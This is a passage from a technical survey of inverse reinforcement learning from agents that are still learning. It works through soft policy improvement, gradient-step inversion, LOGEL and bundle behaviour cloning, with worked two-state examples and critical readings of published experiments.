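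So the sequence can reveal a wrong assumption about the learner, even though it cannot narrow down the reward once the assumptions are right. This example does not prove that three policies will always expose a wrong discount factor. A learner that starts at its soft-optimal policy never changes it, so every discount factor passes the test. The evidence also weakens quickly. An observer who missed the uniform policy and started with the second one would be comparing 6.211 with 6.213, a difference that sampling error would easily hide.

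The test cannot detect a wrong temperature, however many policies the observer sees. Doubling both the reward and the temperature also doubles all the soft action values, so every policy in the sequence stays the same, not only the converged one. In the inversion formula, α multiplies everything on the right-hand side, so an observer who assumes twice the true temperature will infer twice the reward from every update.

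### Learners that take smaller steps

Soft policy improvement is the largest step in a family of updates that Cen and colleagues analyse. For a step of size λ between 0 and 1, the new policy is

π₂(a|s) ∝ π₁(a|s)^(1−λ) · exp(λQ(s, a)/α),

where λ is their learning rate times the temperature, divided by 1 − γ. At λ = 1 the old probabilities drop out. At smaller values the learner moves only part of the way, as many practical algorithms do.

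If the observer knows λ, it can calculate the policy that a full step would have produced. The combination [log π₂ − (1 − λ) log π₁]/λ equals Q/α plus a function of the state, so the lemma applies as before and the observer can recover the reward up to shaping.

If the observer assumes a full step when the learner took a smaller one, substituting the smaller step into the inversion formula shows what goes wrong. Up to shaping, the inferred reward is

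λ · r(s, a) + (1 − λ) · α log π₁(a|s).

This is a weighted average of the true reward and log π₁, where π₁ is the learner's policy before the update. The second term rewards the learner for behaving as before, because π₁ is soft-optimal for it. When λ is small, the observer mostly infers that the learner wants to do what it already does. The error disappears as the learner converges, because the log of a soft-optimal policy is a shaped version of the true reward.

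Suppose the learner in the two-state world takes half steps, but the observer, who knows the rewards for staying, assumes full steps. The observer then infers x = 1.00 from the first update and x = 0.52 from the second, although the true value is 0. Because these estimates disagree, seeing a third policy again lets the observer detect the mistake.

Smaller steps also help an observer who has to estimate probabilities from behaviour. At temperature 0.1, the converged learner leaves B too rarely for most observers to measure. A full step from the uniform policy hardly helps, because the learner would already leave B only about once in 270,000 visits. But with λ = 0.1, the learner leaves B on 22% of visits after its first update. An observer who knows the step size can then measure a difference in action values that would later be almost impossible to measure. The class of indistinguishable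 rewards is the same in all three cases, but an observer with limited data can narrow the reward down to nearly that class only by watching the slow learner.

### Learning from trajectories

In practice the observer sees states and actions, and has to estimate the policies from them first. Caliskan and colleagues show that if the inferred reward predicts the log probabilities of the improved policy to within δ everywhere, then it is within αδ(1 + γ) of some shaped version of the true reward. With α = 1 and γ = 0.5, an error of 0.01 in the log probabilities produces an error of at most 0.015 in the reward.

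The condition is hard to meet because an error in a log probability corresponds to a relative error in the probability. Estimating the 0.223 chance of leaving B with a relative standard error of 1% would take about 35,000 visits to B, and rarer actions would require more visits.

Jacq and colleagues designed an algorithm that combines several noisy updates. The observer receives a batch of trajectories from each successive policy and works in four stages.

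1. It fits a policy to each batch by maximum likelihood, with a penalty that keeps the fitted policies from becoming too deterministic.
2. It trains a separate function to estimate the divergence between each policy and the next. Jacq and colleagues found that separate networks for the policies and the divergences made the targets less noisy and the learned rewards better.
3. It sets the initial reward to the log of a policy fitted to the last batch. This would be the right answer, up to scale and shaping, if the learner had already converged.
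4. It adjusts the reward to fit all the updates at once. Each update has its own recovered reward from the inversion formula, and the algorithm looks for one common reward, plus a different shaping function for each update, that minimises the squared differences.

The last stage needs a separate shaping function for each update because f(s) = −α log Z(s) depends on the old policy. The squared error can reach zero when the policies are exact and the model is correct, but it could not in the discount example because no common reward fits both updates. The remaining error could therefore be used to test the model, although with sampled data the observer would have to distinguish error caused by a wrong model from error caused by noise.

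The third stage is for large problems. Jacq and colleagues found that without it, the fit converged to rewards that did not generalise to states outside the data. With this stage, however, the method starts from an ordinary imitation reward and uses the earlier policies to correct it, which makes it harder to say how much of the final result comes from watching the learner improve.

### The grid-world experiments

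Jacq and colleagues first checked the formula on a small deterministic grid, with a discount factor of 0.96 and a temperature of 0.3. Most cells cost the learner 1 point, and a goal in one corner is worth 10. The observer knew two policies exactly. One was uniform and scored −19.7, and the other was its soft improvement, which scored 0.72. An agent trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the highest possible, with a remaining regret of around 10⁻¹³. The observer had thus found the best policy from two poor ones. (When the observer also assumed that the reward depended only on the state, a further regression recovered it up to a small constant.)

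They then gave the observer 1,000 sampled state-action pairs after each update instead of the exact policies, and tested it on four different learners. The observer always assumed soft policy improvement at temperature 0.7, but only one of the learners used that update, and any learner with an entropy bonus had a temperature of 0.3.

| Learner's algorithm | Observer's score | Learner's best score | Updates observed |
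|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 4.68 ± 0.24 | 4.18 | 3 |
| Soft value iteration | 4.73 ± 0.61 | 3.59 | 20 |
| Q-learning | 3.65 ± 0.78 | 3.99 ± 0.88 | 50 |
| Random improvements | 3.95 ± 0.49 | 1.76 ± 2.64 | 10 |

Soft value iteration updates its action-value estimates a little at a time, without fully evaluating each policy. Q-learning updates them from individual experiences and has no entropy bonus in its values, though here the learner still chose its actions with the exponential rule. Jacq and colleagues generated the "random improvements" without a learning algorithm, by mixing the uniform policy with the optimal one in random proportions.

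The observer scored higher than three of the learners but lower than the Q-learning learner, at 3.65 against 3.99. Jacq and colleagues conclude that the observer outperforms or equals the learner whatever the algorithm. This seems fair given how widely the Q-learning scores vary, but the average scores show no gain over Q-learning. The random improvements are also a weaker test than they appear, because each of those policies already contains some of the optimal policy. An observer could do well by noticing which actions become more common, without a correct model of how the learner updates.

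Even with the learner that matched the model, the observer's 4.68 was one point below the maximum of 5.68. Sampling error must explain some of this gap, and the wrong temperature may explain some too. The wrong temperature makes the inferred reward about 2.3 times too large (0.7/0.3), and an agent that optimised this reward at temperature 0.3 would be less random than the true optimum. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

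### Continuous control

The second set of experiments used four simulated robots from the OpenAI Gym benchmark. Reacher is an arm that has to touch a target, while the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant have to move forward. The learner used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update. PPO keeps the policy fixed while it collects data, which makes each policy easier to estimate. The learner ran 32 copies of the environment in parallel, but the observer saw only one of them, which gave it 2,048 state-action pairs per update.

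The observer inferred a reward from these, again assuming soft improvements at temperature 0.7. It then cloned the learner's last observed behaviour and trained from there with PPO on the inferred reward for about two million more steps. Jacq and colleagues measured the resulting policy by the true reward, on a scale where the first policy the observer saw scores 0 and the last scores 1.

| Robot | Learner's updates shown to the observer | Observer's final score |
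|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 10 to 20 | 1.54 ± 0.11 |
| HalfCheetah | 30 to 40 | 1.40 ± 0.25 |
| Ant | 10 to 30, every fifth | 1.53 ± 0.60 |
| Hopper | 10 to 30, every fifth | −0.99 ± 0.78 |

On three of the robots, the observer went about 50% farther than the learner had while being watched. On Hopper, it did far worse than even the first policy it saw. Jacq and colleagues suggest that because the robot often falls over early in training and stays down, the observer may infer that lying on the ground is rewarded, but they did not test this. Ramponi and colleagues later reran the method and also found that it failed on Hopper.

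The paper lists these scores beside published results for two methods that imitate experts, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) and discriminator-actor-critic (DAC). DAC scored 0.99 on Reacher and Hopper, 1.15 on HalfCheetah and 1.12 on Ant. AIRL scored 1.01 on HalfCheetah and 0.80 on Ant. A score of 1 is the performance of a near-optimal expert for the imitation methods, but for Jacq and colleagues it is the performance of a learner that they stopped early, so a score of 1.54 against 0.99 does not show that their method did better.

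Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a robot's return starts at 0, the learner reaches 400 by the end of the observation, and an expert would earn 1,000. An observer who learns from the learner and reaches 600 scores 1.5 relative to the learner. An observer who imitates the expert and reaches 990 scores only 0.99 relative to the expert, although its robot performs far better. Jacq and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute scores differ, and add that imitation methods are not designed to outperform the agent they observe.

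A more useful comparison, which the paper does not report, would be with an observer who saw only the same learner's last policy, inferred a reward from it, and trained for the same two million steps. Such an observer might also score above 1, since PPO learners act with some random noise that further training could remove. The results show that an agent trained on the inferred reward can outperform the learner's last observed policy on three of the four robots, but without this baseline we can't tell how much the earlier policies contributed.

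There is also reason to expect the contribution to be small. Cen and colleagues describe PPO as a generalisation of natural policy gradient methods, and the entropy-regularised form of those methods gives the update with step size λ. If PPO's cautious updates behave roughly like those with a small λ, an observer who assumes full steps will infer from each update mostly a reward for the policy the learner already had. Ramponi and colleagues also object to the model, pointing out that many algorithms, and people, sometimes get worse as they learn. However, as Caliskan and colleagues note, the inversion depends on the learner following the assumed update rule, not on its performance improving.

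### Inversion with a single policy

The best-developed uses of the inversion have since dropped the learner. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, start from an expert's demonstrations and fit a policy q to them. They treat q as the result of one regularised update from a prior policy p, which they take to be uniform. The update is π(a|s) ∝ p(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/α), and inverting it gives

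r(s, a) = α log[q(a|s)/p(a|s)] + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)].

The log-ratio is therefore a shaped version of the reward, and the fitted policy is already optimal for it. Watson and colleagues credit Jacq and colleagues with a similar inversion between two successive policies. Watson and colleagues assume p, however, and the observer never sees the learner at an earlier stage. If p is uniform, the log-ratio is the log of the policy plus a constant, as it is for any converged soft-optimal agent.

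The purpose is to improve the fitted policy with more experience. Methods that learn a reward and a policy together often ruin a good initial policy before they improve it, because the early reward estimates are poor. Starting from a reward that already favours the fitted policy is meant to avoid this. In demonstrated states, the log-ratio is positive for actions like the expert's and negative for others. In unfamiliar states, it is close to zero if the fitted policy falls back to the prior there, which gives the agent a reason to return to demonstrated states.

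Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, apply the method to pi-0.5, a large pretrained model for controlling robots. They freeze the model and train a smaller policy whose actions they average with the large model's. Performance held steady or improved on all six simulated manipulation tasks, with success rates of at least 90% on five. On a real robot, the method succeeded at a manipulation task after less than 30 minutes of interaction. A first attempt, in which the small policy predicted only a correction to the large model's actions, gave a poor reward. Scherer and colleagues think such a policy captures the large model's errors more than the demonstrated behaviour, which makes expert and non-expert actions harder to tell apart.

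## A learner that follows the gradient

A soft policy improvement rebuilds the whole policy at once from its action values. Many practical learners instead keep a list of policy parameters and repeatedly adjust them in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. Ramponi and colleagues chose these policy gradient methods as their model of a learner because many successful algorithms use them and some evidence suggests that people learn in a similar way. The model also allows for setbacks, because a gradient step that is too large can make the policy worse.

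Let J(θ) be the expected return of the policy with parameters θ. The learner moves from θ₁ to

θ₂ = θ₁ + η∇J(θ₁),

where the gradient ∇J lists how fast J rises with each parameter, and η is the learning rate.

### One exact step

The simplest case is a tabular softmax policy, which has a separate parameter θ(s, a) for every state-action pair and gives each action a probability proportional to exp(θ(s, a)). The policy gradient theorem, a standard result, gives the slope of J in any parameter as

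Σ_s d(s) Σ_b [slope of π(b|s)] · Q(s, b),

where d(s) is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits s. For a softmax policy, θ(s, a) affects only the probabilities in s. The slope of π(b|s) is π(a|s)(1 − π(a|s)) when b is a, and −π(b|s)π(a|s) for every other action. Substituting these into the sum leaves π(a|s)Q(s, a) − π(a|s)V(s), so

∂J/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s, a),

where A(s, a) is the advantage. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, and *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) give the same formula with visit frequencies that sum to 1.

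An observer who knows the learning rate and the transition probabilities can calculate d(s) and divide each parameter's change by η · d(s) · π(a|s) to get the advantages. Without the division, the observer can rank the options wrongly. Mei and colleagues use an example with three options worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and a learner that starts by choosing them with probabilities 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The second option's parameter rises over four times as much as the first's, only because the learner tries it more often. Dividing by the probabilities gives advantages of 0.851 and 0.751, which are in the right order.

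From the definition of the advantage,

r(s, a) = A(s, a) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)].

The observer doesn't know V and can't learn it from the step. For any function v of the state, the reward A(s, a) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)] gives the old policy the value v and the same advantages, because a policy's average advantage in each state is zero. One exact step therefore determines the reward up to potential shaping. Skalse and Abate use the advantages of a fixed policy as a standard representative of this class. They prove that two rewards have the same advantages exactly when they differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution.

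The result requires the learner to visit every state, since the gradient is zero in a state with d(s) = 0 whatever the reward there. The observer doesn't need to see the parameters, because the changes in a state's parameters always add up to zero. Subtracting the average change in log probability across the state's actions from each action's change therefore recovers the parameter changes.

Suppose the learner in the two-state world starts from the uniform policy with a learning rate of 1. Each state-action pair has a discounted frequency of 0.5, and the advantages are ±0.125 in A and ±0.625 in B, so the parameters change by ±0.0625 in A and ±0.3125 in B. The log-odds of leaving A rise by 0.125 and those of staying in B by 0.625. The new policy therefore leaves A with probability 0.531 and stays in B with probability 0.651. If x is unknown, the log-odds changes are 0.125(1 + x) and 0.625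 − 0.375x, and setting either equal to its value above gives x = 0.

### The same learner after it converges

Without an entropy bonus, this learner approaches but never reaches a policy that always takes the best action. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* points out that a softmax policy becomes deterministic only as its parameters go to infinity. Mei and colleagues prove that the gap between the learner's return and the optimal return after t updates shrinks in proportion to 1/t and no faster. In the two-state world, the learner still leaves B about once in 4,500 visits after 1,000 updates. An observer who started watching then would in effect see the deterministic policy, which is compatible with every x up to 1.5.

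Learners with very different values of x end up with this policy, provided their steps are small enough, but they start out differently:

| x | First change in log-odds of leaving A | First change in log-odds of staying in B | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Leave A, stay in B |
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.625 | Leave A, stay in B |
| −1 | 0 | 1.00 | Leave A, stay in B |
| −5 | −0.50 | 2.50 | Leave A, stay in B |

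With x = −5, the learner at first becomes less likely to leave A, because under the uniform policy it would leave B half the time and incur the penalty. Going to B becomes worthwhile only after the learner learns to stay there.

For a gradient learner, the answer to Russell's question is yes. The converged policy gives only inequalities on the reward, while one exact step determines the reward up to one free number per state. For a soft policy improver, the two observations were equally informative because its entropy bonus keeps the converged policy from becoming deterministic.

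Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. An observer who has seen one exact step can therefore rank every policy in this environment, even without knowing the learning rate. Seeing just an optimal policy guarantees the right ranking only if the environment has a single state and two actions.

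Some gradient learners have an entropy bonus, and Mei and colleagues show that they converge much faster, to the soft-optimal policy. An observer who overlooks a bonus with temperature α will infer, up to shaping, the reward r(s, a) − α log π₁(a|s), where π₁ is the policy before the step. If π₁ is uniform, the extra term is a constant and does no harm. But near convergence it cancels the reward, up to shaping, and the observer infers a reward that favors no policy over any other.

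### Reward features and least squares

Ramponi and colleagues designed an algorithm called LOGEL (Learning Observing a Gradient not-Expert Learner) for policies with any differentiable set of parameters, including neural networks. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of q known features,

r(s, a) = ω₁φ₁(s, a) + … + ω_qφ_q(s, a),

so the observer only has to find the weights ω. In a driving task, the features might be the time taken and whether the car crashes.

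The expected return is the same weighted sum of the features' expected discounted totals. Its gradient is therefore linear in the weights as well, and can be written as Dω. The matrix D has a row for each policy parameter and a column for each feature, and its entries show how fast each feature's total changes with each parameter. Every update gives the observer a set of linear equations,

θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = ηₜDₜω.

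LOGEL chooses the weights that minimise the squared difference between the two sides, summed over all the updates. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ω̂ = (Σ ηₜ²DₜᵀDₜ)⁻¹ · Σ ηₜDₜᵀ(θₜ₊₁ − θₜ).

The formula works only if the matrix in the first bracket is invertible, which Ramponi and colleagues state as a full-rank condition. This condition fails if some combination of features amounts to shaping. Shaping adds the same amount to the expected return of every policy, so that amount has zero gradient at every step, however the policy is parameterized. Dₜ times that combination of features is therefore zero at every step, and the matrix stays singular no matter how long the observer watches.

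The full-rank condition thus assumes that the features cannot represent shaping. In the two-state world, giving each of the four state-action pairs its own feature would violate this condition, because the matrix would have rank 2. When the matrix is singular or nearly so, Ramponi and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on large weights. This produces a unique answer, but the penalty, not the learner's behaviour, determines that answer along the shaping directions.

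Their own grid world appears to violate the condition. It has five regions with weights of −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0, and the features indicate which region the learner is in. If every cell belongs to exactly one region, the five features always add up to 1. Reaching the last region sends the learner back to the start without ending the process, so with a discount factor of 0.96 the features' discounted totals add up to 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25 under every policy. Adding the same constant to all five weights therefore leaves every exact gradient unchanged.

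In the experiments, LOGEL estimates the matrix from sampled runs, and sampling noise makes it invertible. The choice of weights also helps hide the problem. They average −0.4, so an observer who wrongly shifted them to average zero would be off by only 0.10 after scaling both sets to length 1. The same mistake would cause a far larger error with weights of 7, 9, 5, 17 and 10, which describe the same task.

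A constant added to the reward can affect the gradient if the learner's actions can end the process. Skalse and colleagues define shaping so that f is zero in terminal states, which rules out the nonzero constant f that would make the added constant undetectable.

### When more steps help

For a tabular policy, one exact gradient step determines the reward up to shaping, so further steps add nothing. But a policy with d parameters gives only d equations per step, so if the reward has more than d features, one step can't determine their weights.

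Suppose the learner in the two-state world has a single parameter, the log-odds of choosing to be in B next, whichever state it is in. Suppose also that the observer knows the rewards for staying but doesn't know x or y, the reward for leaving A. If p is the probability of choosing B, the slope of the expected return in p is

0.5 + 2p + (1.5 − 2p)y + (0.5 − 2p)x.

At the uniform policy the slope is 1.5 + 0.5y − 0.5x, so the observer learns from the first step only that x and y are equal. With a learning rate of 1, that step raises p to 0.593, where the slope is 1.685 + 0.315y − 0.685x. The second step therefore gives a different equation, because the same rewards affect the gradient differently at a different policy. Together, the two equations give x = y = 0.

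In general, two rewards remain indistinguishable if the difference between their expected returns has zero gradient at every policy the learner passes through. Shaping always satisfies this condition. Other changes to the reward can satisfy it too when the policy has few parameters and the learner takes few steps.

### Unknown learning rates

The observer usually doesn't know the learning rates, so LOGEL estimates them along with the weights. It alternates between two steps, each of which has an exact solution. With the rates held fixed, it finds the weights by least squares. With the weights held fixed, it finds each rate by comparing the observed change with the predicted gradient gₜ = Dₜω:

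η̂ₜ = max(ε, gₜ·(θₜ₊₁ − θₜ) / gₜ·gₜ).

The small positive number ε keeps the rates above zero. Without it, the algorithm could fit every step equally well with a reward of the opposite sign.

Doubling the weights and halving every learning rate leaves all the predicted steps the same, so the observer can recover the weights only up to positive scaling. The starting point of the alternation settles the scale. In the two-state world with only x unknown, the known reward of 1 for staying in B removes this ambiguity. The first change in A is 0.2 times the change in B whatever the learning rate, so

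0.125(1 + x) = 0.2(0.625 − 0.375x),

which gives x = 0 and then a learning rate of 1.

If the learning rate can vary freely, the observer loses more information about the reward when the policy has few parameters. With only one parameter, the size of each step carries no information, so the observer learns only whether the expected return rises or falls as the parameter increases.

### The two error bounds

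So far the observer has known the matrices Dₜ exactly. In practice it estimates them from n runs of each policy. Ramponi and colleagues first bound the error in the weights for an observer who knows the policy parameters and learning rates and sees m updates. With high probability, it is at most a constant times

(M/λ) · √(dq · log(2/δ)/(2n)) · (√(log(dq)/m) + √(dq)).

M bounds the size of the derivatives, λ is a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of the estimated matrix that LOGEL inverts, and δ is part of the allowed probability of failure. Only one of the two terms in the last bracket shrinks as m grows. For 20 policy parameters and 5 reward features, with λ held fixed, going from one update to infinitely many lowers the bound by only 18%. Quadrupling the number of runs per policy would halve the bound.

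Errors in the estimates of Dₜ cause this. Positive and negative errors cancel over many updates, but the least-squares formula also contains DₜᵀDₜ, where the errors are squared and so cannot cancel. Ramponi and colleagues call the result an intrinsic bias and report that it made no visible difference in their experiments.

The second bound covers an observer who sees only states and actions and has to estimate the policies as well. It applies to a single update with a learning rate of 1, and to policies that draw a numerical action from a normal distribution whose mean is linear in features of the state. The error is then at most a constant times

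[(M + M_S²M_R)/σ] · √(log(2/δ)/(nκ)),

where M_S and M_R bound the state and reward features, σ is the smallest singular value of D, and κ is larger when the learner visits more varied states. This bound goes to zero as the number of runs grows. But if the features leave room for shaping, σ is zero and the bound is infinite. The first bound uses the estimated matrix, in which noise can disguise the same problem.

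### The LOGEL experiments

In their first grid-world experiment, Ramponi and colleagues gave the observer the true policy parameters of a gradient learner. With enough sampled runs, the observer could recover good weights from a single update. With only five runs of 20 steps from each policy, it could compensate for the noise by watching more updates, up to ten, although the first bound implies that this would help little.

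They then hid the parameters and tested four learners: a gradient learner, Q-learning, soft policy improvement and soft value iteration. LOGEL recovered useful weights for all of them. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed on the gradient learner, which is unsurprising because it treats small steps as full soft improvements. It also needed more updates than LOGEL on Q-learning and soft value iteration.

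In the robot experiments, which used Reacher and Hopper, the learner trained with PPO and so did not follow the plain gradient. The observer watched updates 10 to 20, inferred a reward and trained a new policy on it from the learner's starting point. LOGEL found a useful reward for both robots, though the new policy learned more slowly on Reacher than the learner had. The method of Jacq and colleagues again failed on Hopper. A third method, T-REX, which assumes only that later behaviour is better than earlier behaviour, did well on Hopper but failed on Reacher.

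These results support the gradient model less than they seem to, because the methods also started with different information about the reward. T-REX and the method of Jacq and colleagues had to fit neural networks, while on Hopper LOGEL had to find only two weights, one on the distance moved and one on the effort used. In the standard version of the task, the true reward consists of these two terms and a bonus for staying upright. An observer with such good features might find a decent reward even with a poor model of how the learner updates. A fairer test would give every method the same features and include an observer who fits their weights to the last policy alone.

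Ramponi and colleagues also ran a preliminary test in a traffic simulator, where a car had to cross a junction. The observer saw ten updates of a rule-based policy, which it approximated with a linear one. After normalisation the weights were:

| Feature | True weight | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.0017 | 0.0401 |
| Jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration) | 0.0003 | 0.0174 |
| Harsh slowing | 0.0000 | 0.0001 |
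| Crash | 0.9980 | 0.9424 |

They describe the recovered weights as quite similar to the real ones. The weights are in the right order, and crashes still dominate. But a crash is as bad as about 590 units of time under the true weights, and only about 24 under the recovered ones. A car that optimised the recovered reward would accept roughly 25 times as much risk of a crash to save the same amount of time. When a reward has to balance a rare disaster against everyday costs, the similarity of the weights is a poor guide to how safe the resulting behaviour would be.

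### Recovering the return without features

LOGEL needs features chosen in advance. Krishnamurthy (2025) avoids this requirement in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* by trying to recover the expected return J(θ) as a function of the policy parameters, rather than the reward of each action.

The observer watches many gradient learners that start from random parameters. Each change in a learner's parameters, divided by a step size, gives a noisy estimate of the gradient at that point. The observer moves its own point through parameter space, at each step following the latest gradient estimate and adding random noise. The estimate gets more weight the closer the learner was to the observer's point. Krishnamurthy shows that the point eventually visits each region with a frequency proportional to exp(βJ), so the logarithm of a histogram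 of its visits gives βJ plus a constant.

The factor β is the ratio of the learner's step size to the observer's. If the observer doesn't know the learner's step size, it can recover J only up to scale, as with LOGEL. Shaping changes only the unknown constant. The observer can thus rank the learner's possible policies without knowing anything about the transition probabilities. But it cannot predict what the learner would do in a different environment, because that would require knowing the reward itself.

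*Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics* (2023) proves how the error of this approach depends on the amount of data. Learners rarely pass through the exact point where the observer needs a gradient, so a recent extension, *Malliavin Calculus for Counterfactual Gradient Estimation in Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), estimates what the gradient would have been there. Its demonstration uses a learner with a single parameter, and the observer also sees the first and second derivatives of the loss along the learner's path, which is much more information than most observers could get.

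### Seeing only the actions

LOGEL needs a separate batch of runs from every policy, but a learner that updates after every run or action doesn't provide one. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar and colleagues address this with "bundle behaviour cloning". If the learning rate is small, consecutive policies are nearly the same, so the observer can group B consecutive runs and fit one policy to all of them. The observer then treats the change in the fitted parameters from one bundle to the next as the learner's update, and trains a neural network to predict the rewards that would explain it, so the reward doesn't have to be linear in known features.

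A larger bundle contains more data but mixes policies that differ more. Suppose each run has T steps, the learner's policy is one of |Π| possible policies, and the action probabilities of consecutive policies differ by at most ε in total variation, a distance that is never more than 1. Sivakumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected squared distance between the fitted policy and the first policy in the bundle is at most

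4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4 log(|Π|/δ)/(BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)².

The middle term is sampling error, which falls as the bundle grows. The first term arises because the policies in a bundle visit different states, and the last because they choose different actions. If ε is small enough to ignore the last term, the best bundle size is about

B = √[(1 − γ) log(|Π|/δ)/(γεT)],

so a learner that changes more slowly allows larger bundles. For comparison, fitting a policy to a single run has an error bound of 2 log(|Π|/δ)/T. Bundling can improve on this only with at least three runs.

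The experiments used bundles of 15 runs, each 15 steps long, and a discount factor of 0.999, so the first term is about 56,000 times ε. The bound therefore guarantees nothing unless consecutive policies differ by less than 0.00002. The bound is probably far too pessimistic here, because the factor 1/(1 − γ) allows for a horizon of around 1,000 steps and the runs ended after 15. In practice, Sivakumar and colleagues chose the bundle size by checking how fast the fitted parameters changed from bundle to bundle.

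The learner had to cross a 7-by-7 grid to a goal with a reward of 20, through cells with penalties between 2 and 5. After 5,000 runs, its own policy earned an average of 57.5. A new policy trained on the inferred reward earned 57.8, and the inferred reward correctly marked the goal and the best route. The observer could recover the rough shape of the reward from the first 750 runs. When Sivakumar and colleagues repeated the fit ten times, the estimates varied least in the cells the learner visited most.

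An observer who sees only actions also has to guess how the learner parameterizes its policy, which an observer of a soft policy improver doesn't need to know. Suppose the log-odds of staying in B are twice a single parameter, instead of the difference between two parameters as in the tabular policy. With the same policy, reward and learning rate, the learner's change in B would be 1.25. An observer who assumed the tabular form would solve 0.625 − 0.375x = 1.25 and infer x = −1.67. The change in A would still imply x = 0, so in this example the observer could notice that something was wrong.

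Sivakumar and colleagues tested this by fitting networks of the wrong size. The learner's network had two layers and 16 hidden units.

| Observer's network | Average reward of the new policy |
|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 hidden units (correct) | 57.8 ± 0.9 |
| 2 layers, 8 hidden units | 57.9 ± 1.2 |
| 2 layers, 24 hidden units | 57.9 ± 1.3 |
| 2 layers, 32 hidden units | 46.9 ± 3.9 |
| 3 layers, 16 hidden units | 52.2 ± 3.0 |
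| 5 layers, 16 hidden units | 54.9 ± 1.3 |

Small mismatches did no damage and some larger ones did, but without a clear pattern: five layers worked better than three.

### Updates that use the immediate reward

Sivakumar and colleagues say that their learner uses REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm. After each action, REINFORCE normally changes the parameters by

η · γᵗ · Gₜ · ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ),

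where Gₜ is the return, the discounted sum of all rewards from that action onward. Their formula has the immediate reward in place of Gₜ. A learner that really updates in this way ignores the later consequences of its actions, and on average it doesn't follow the gradient of the expected return.

For a tabular policy, the average update is then η · d(s) · π(a|s) times the difference between r(s, a) and the policy's average immediate reward in s. In the two-state world, the learner would never learn to leave A, because both actions there earn 0. In B, the log-odds of staying would change by 0.5(1 − x), so an observer could solve for x directly, without accounting for future values. But adding any function of the state to the reward would leave these average updates unchanged, so one number per state cannot be determined from them, as with a true gradient.

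Individual updates reveal more, because an observer who sees the parameters before and after a single action knows everything in the formula except the immediate reward, and can solve for it. Suppose the learner has a uniform policy and a learning rate of 1, and its first action is to stay in B. Its two parameters for B then change by ±0.5 if the reward is 1, or by ±0.75 if the reward is 1.5, as it is under the shaped reward from the two-state table. The observer can therefore tell the two rewards apart from one update, and can also learn the reward's level and scale. No number of exact gradient steps could distinguish the two rewards, because the true policy gradient is the same for both.

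Ordinary REINFORCE exposes almost as much to an observer who sees every update within a run. Each update gives the return Gₜ, and Gₜ − γGₜ₊₁ is the immediate reward. The shaping ambiguity disappears because the learner is reacting to one sampled outcome, whereas the exact gradient averages over all of them. Many learners, however, subtract a baseline b(s) from the return to reduce noise. The same calculation then gives

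r − b(sₜ) + γb(sₜ₊₁),

which is the reward shaped by −b. If the observer doesn't know the baseline, the shaping ambiguity returns in full.

The observer in the grid-world experiment could not use any of this, because it never saw individual updates. Each bundle combined 225 actions into one fitted policy, so the observer saw something closer to the average update. Sivakumar and colleagues also normalised the true and inferred rewards before comparing them, so the match doesn't show whether the observer recovered the reward's level or scale.

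## A learner known only to improve, or to end up nearly optimal

An observer who inverts a soft improvement or a gradient step has to know the learner's update rule, and often its step size. Someone watching a friend learn chess knows neither, but may still be confident that the friend plays better in June than in March, or that in a few years the friend will rarely blunder. These assumptions are safer, but they narrow down the reward much less.

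### Each improvement gives one inequality

Suppose the observer sees two policies with occupancy measures d₁ and d₂, and assumes only that the second earns more. In terms of the rewards, this means that

Σ [d₂(s, a) − d₁(s, a)] · r(s, a) > 0.

This single linear inequality rules out half of all possible rewards.

In the two-state world, moving from the uniform policy to the final one (leave A, stay in B) lowers the frequencies of staying in A and leaving B by 0.5 each and raises the frequency of staying in B by 1. The inequality becomes 1 − 0.5x > 0, so x < 2. An observer who assumes that the final policy is optimal can already infer x ≤ 1.5 from that policy alone. An optimal policy earns at least as much as any other, so comparing it with an earlier policy adds almost nothing. Comparing two earlier policies can add more.

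For example, suppose the learner first learns to leave A while still choosing at random in B. Its return goes from 0.5 + 0.5x to 0.6 + 0.6x, which is an improvement only if x > −1. When it then learns to stay in B, its return becomes 1.5, which is an improvement only if x < 1.5. The observer can therefore place x between −1 and 1.5 without assuming that the final policy is optimal.

Strict improvement also rules out every constant reward, including zero. But it cannot distinguish a reward from versions of it changed by shaping or positive scaling. After any finite number of strict inequalities, the remaining rewards still fill a region with as many dimensions as the whole reward space.

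*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) proves that a complete ranking of all policies never leaves more ambiguity about the reward than the optimal policy alone. Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that such a ranking can at most narrow the ambiguity to shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. A learner that passes through m policies supplies only m − 1 independent comparisons, from which the rest follow. Brown and colleagues also calculate that random comparisons would shrink the set of possible rewards exponentially, with seven removing 99% of the wrong ones, but they note that nobody can sample comparisons this way. A learner's comparisons are far from random, because successive policies resemble each other and often improve in the same respect.

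### A learner that switches greedily

The observer can infer more if it knows that the learner is greedy, switching in every state to the action with the highest advantage under its current policy. Each switch then gives an inequality for every action the learner could have chosen instead.

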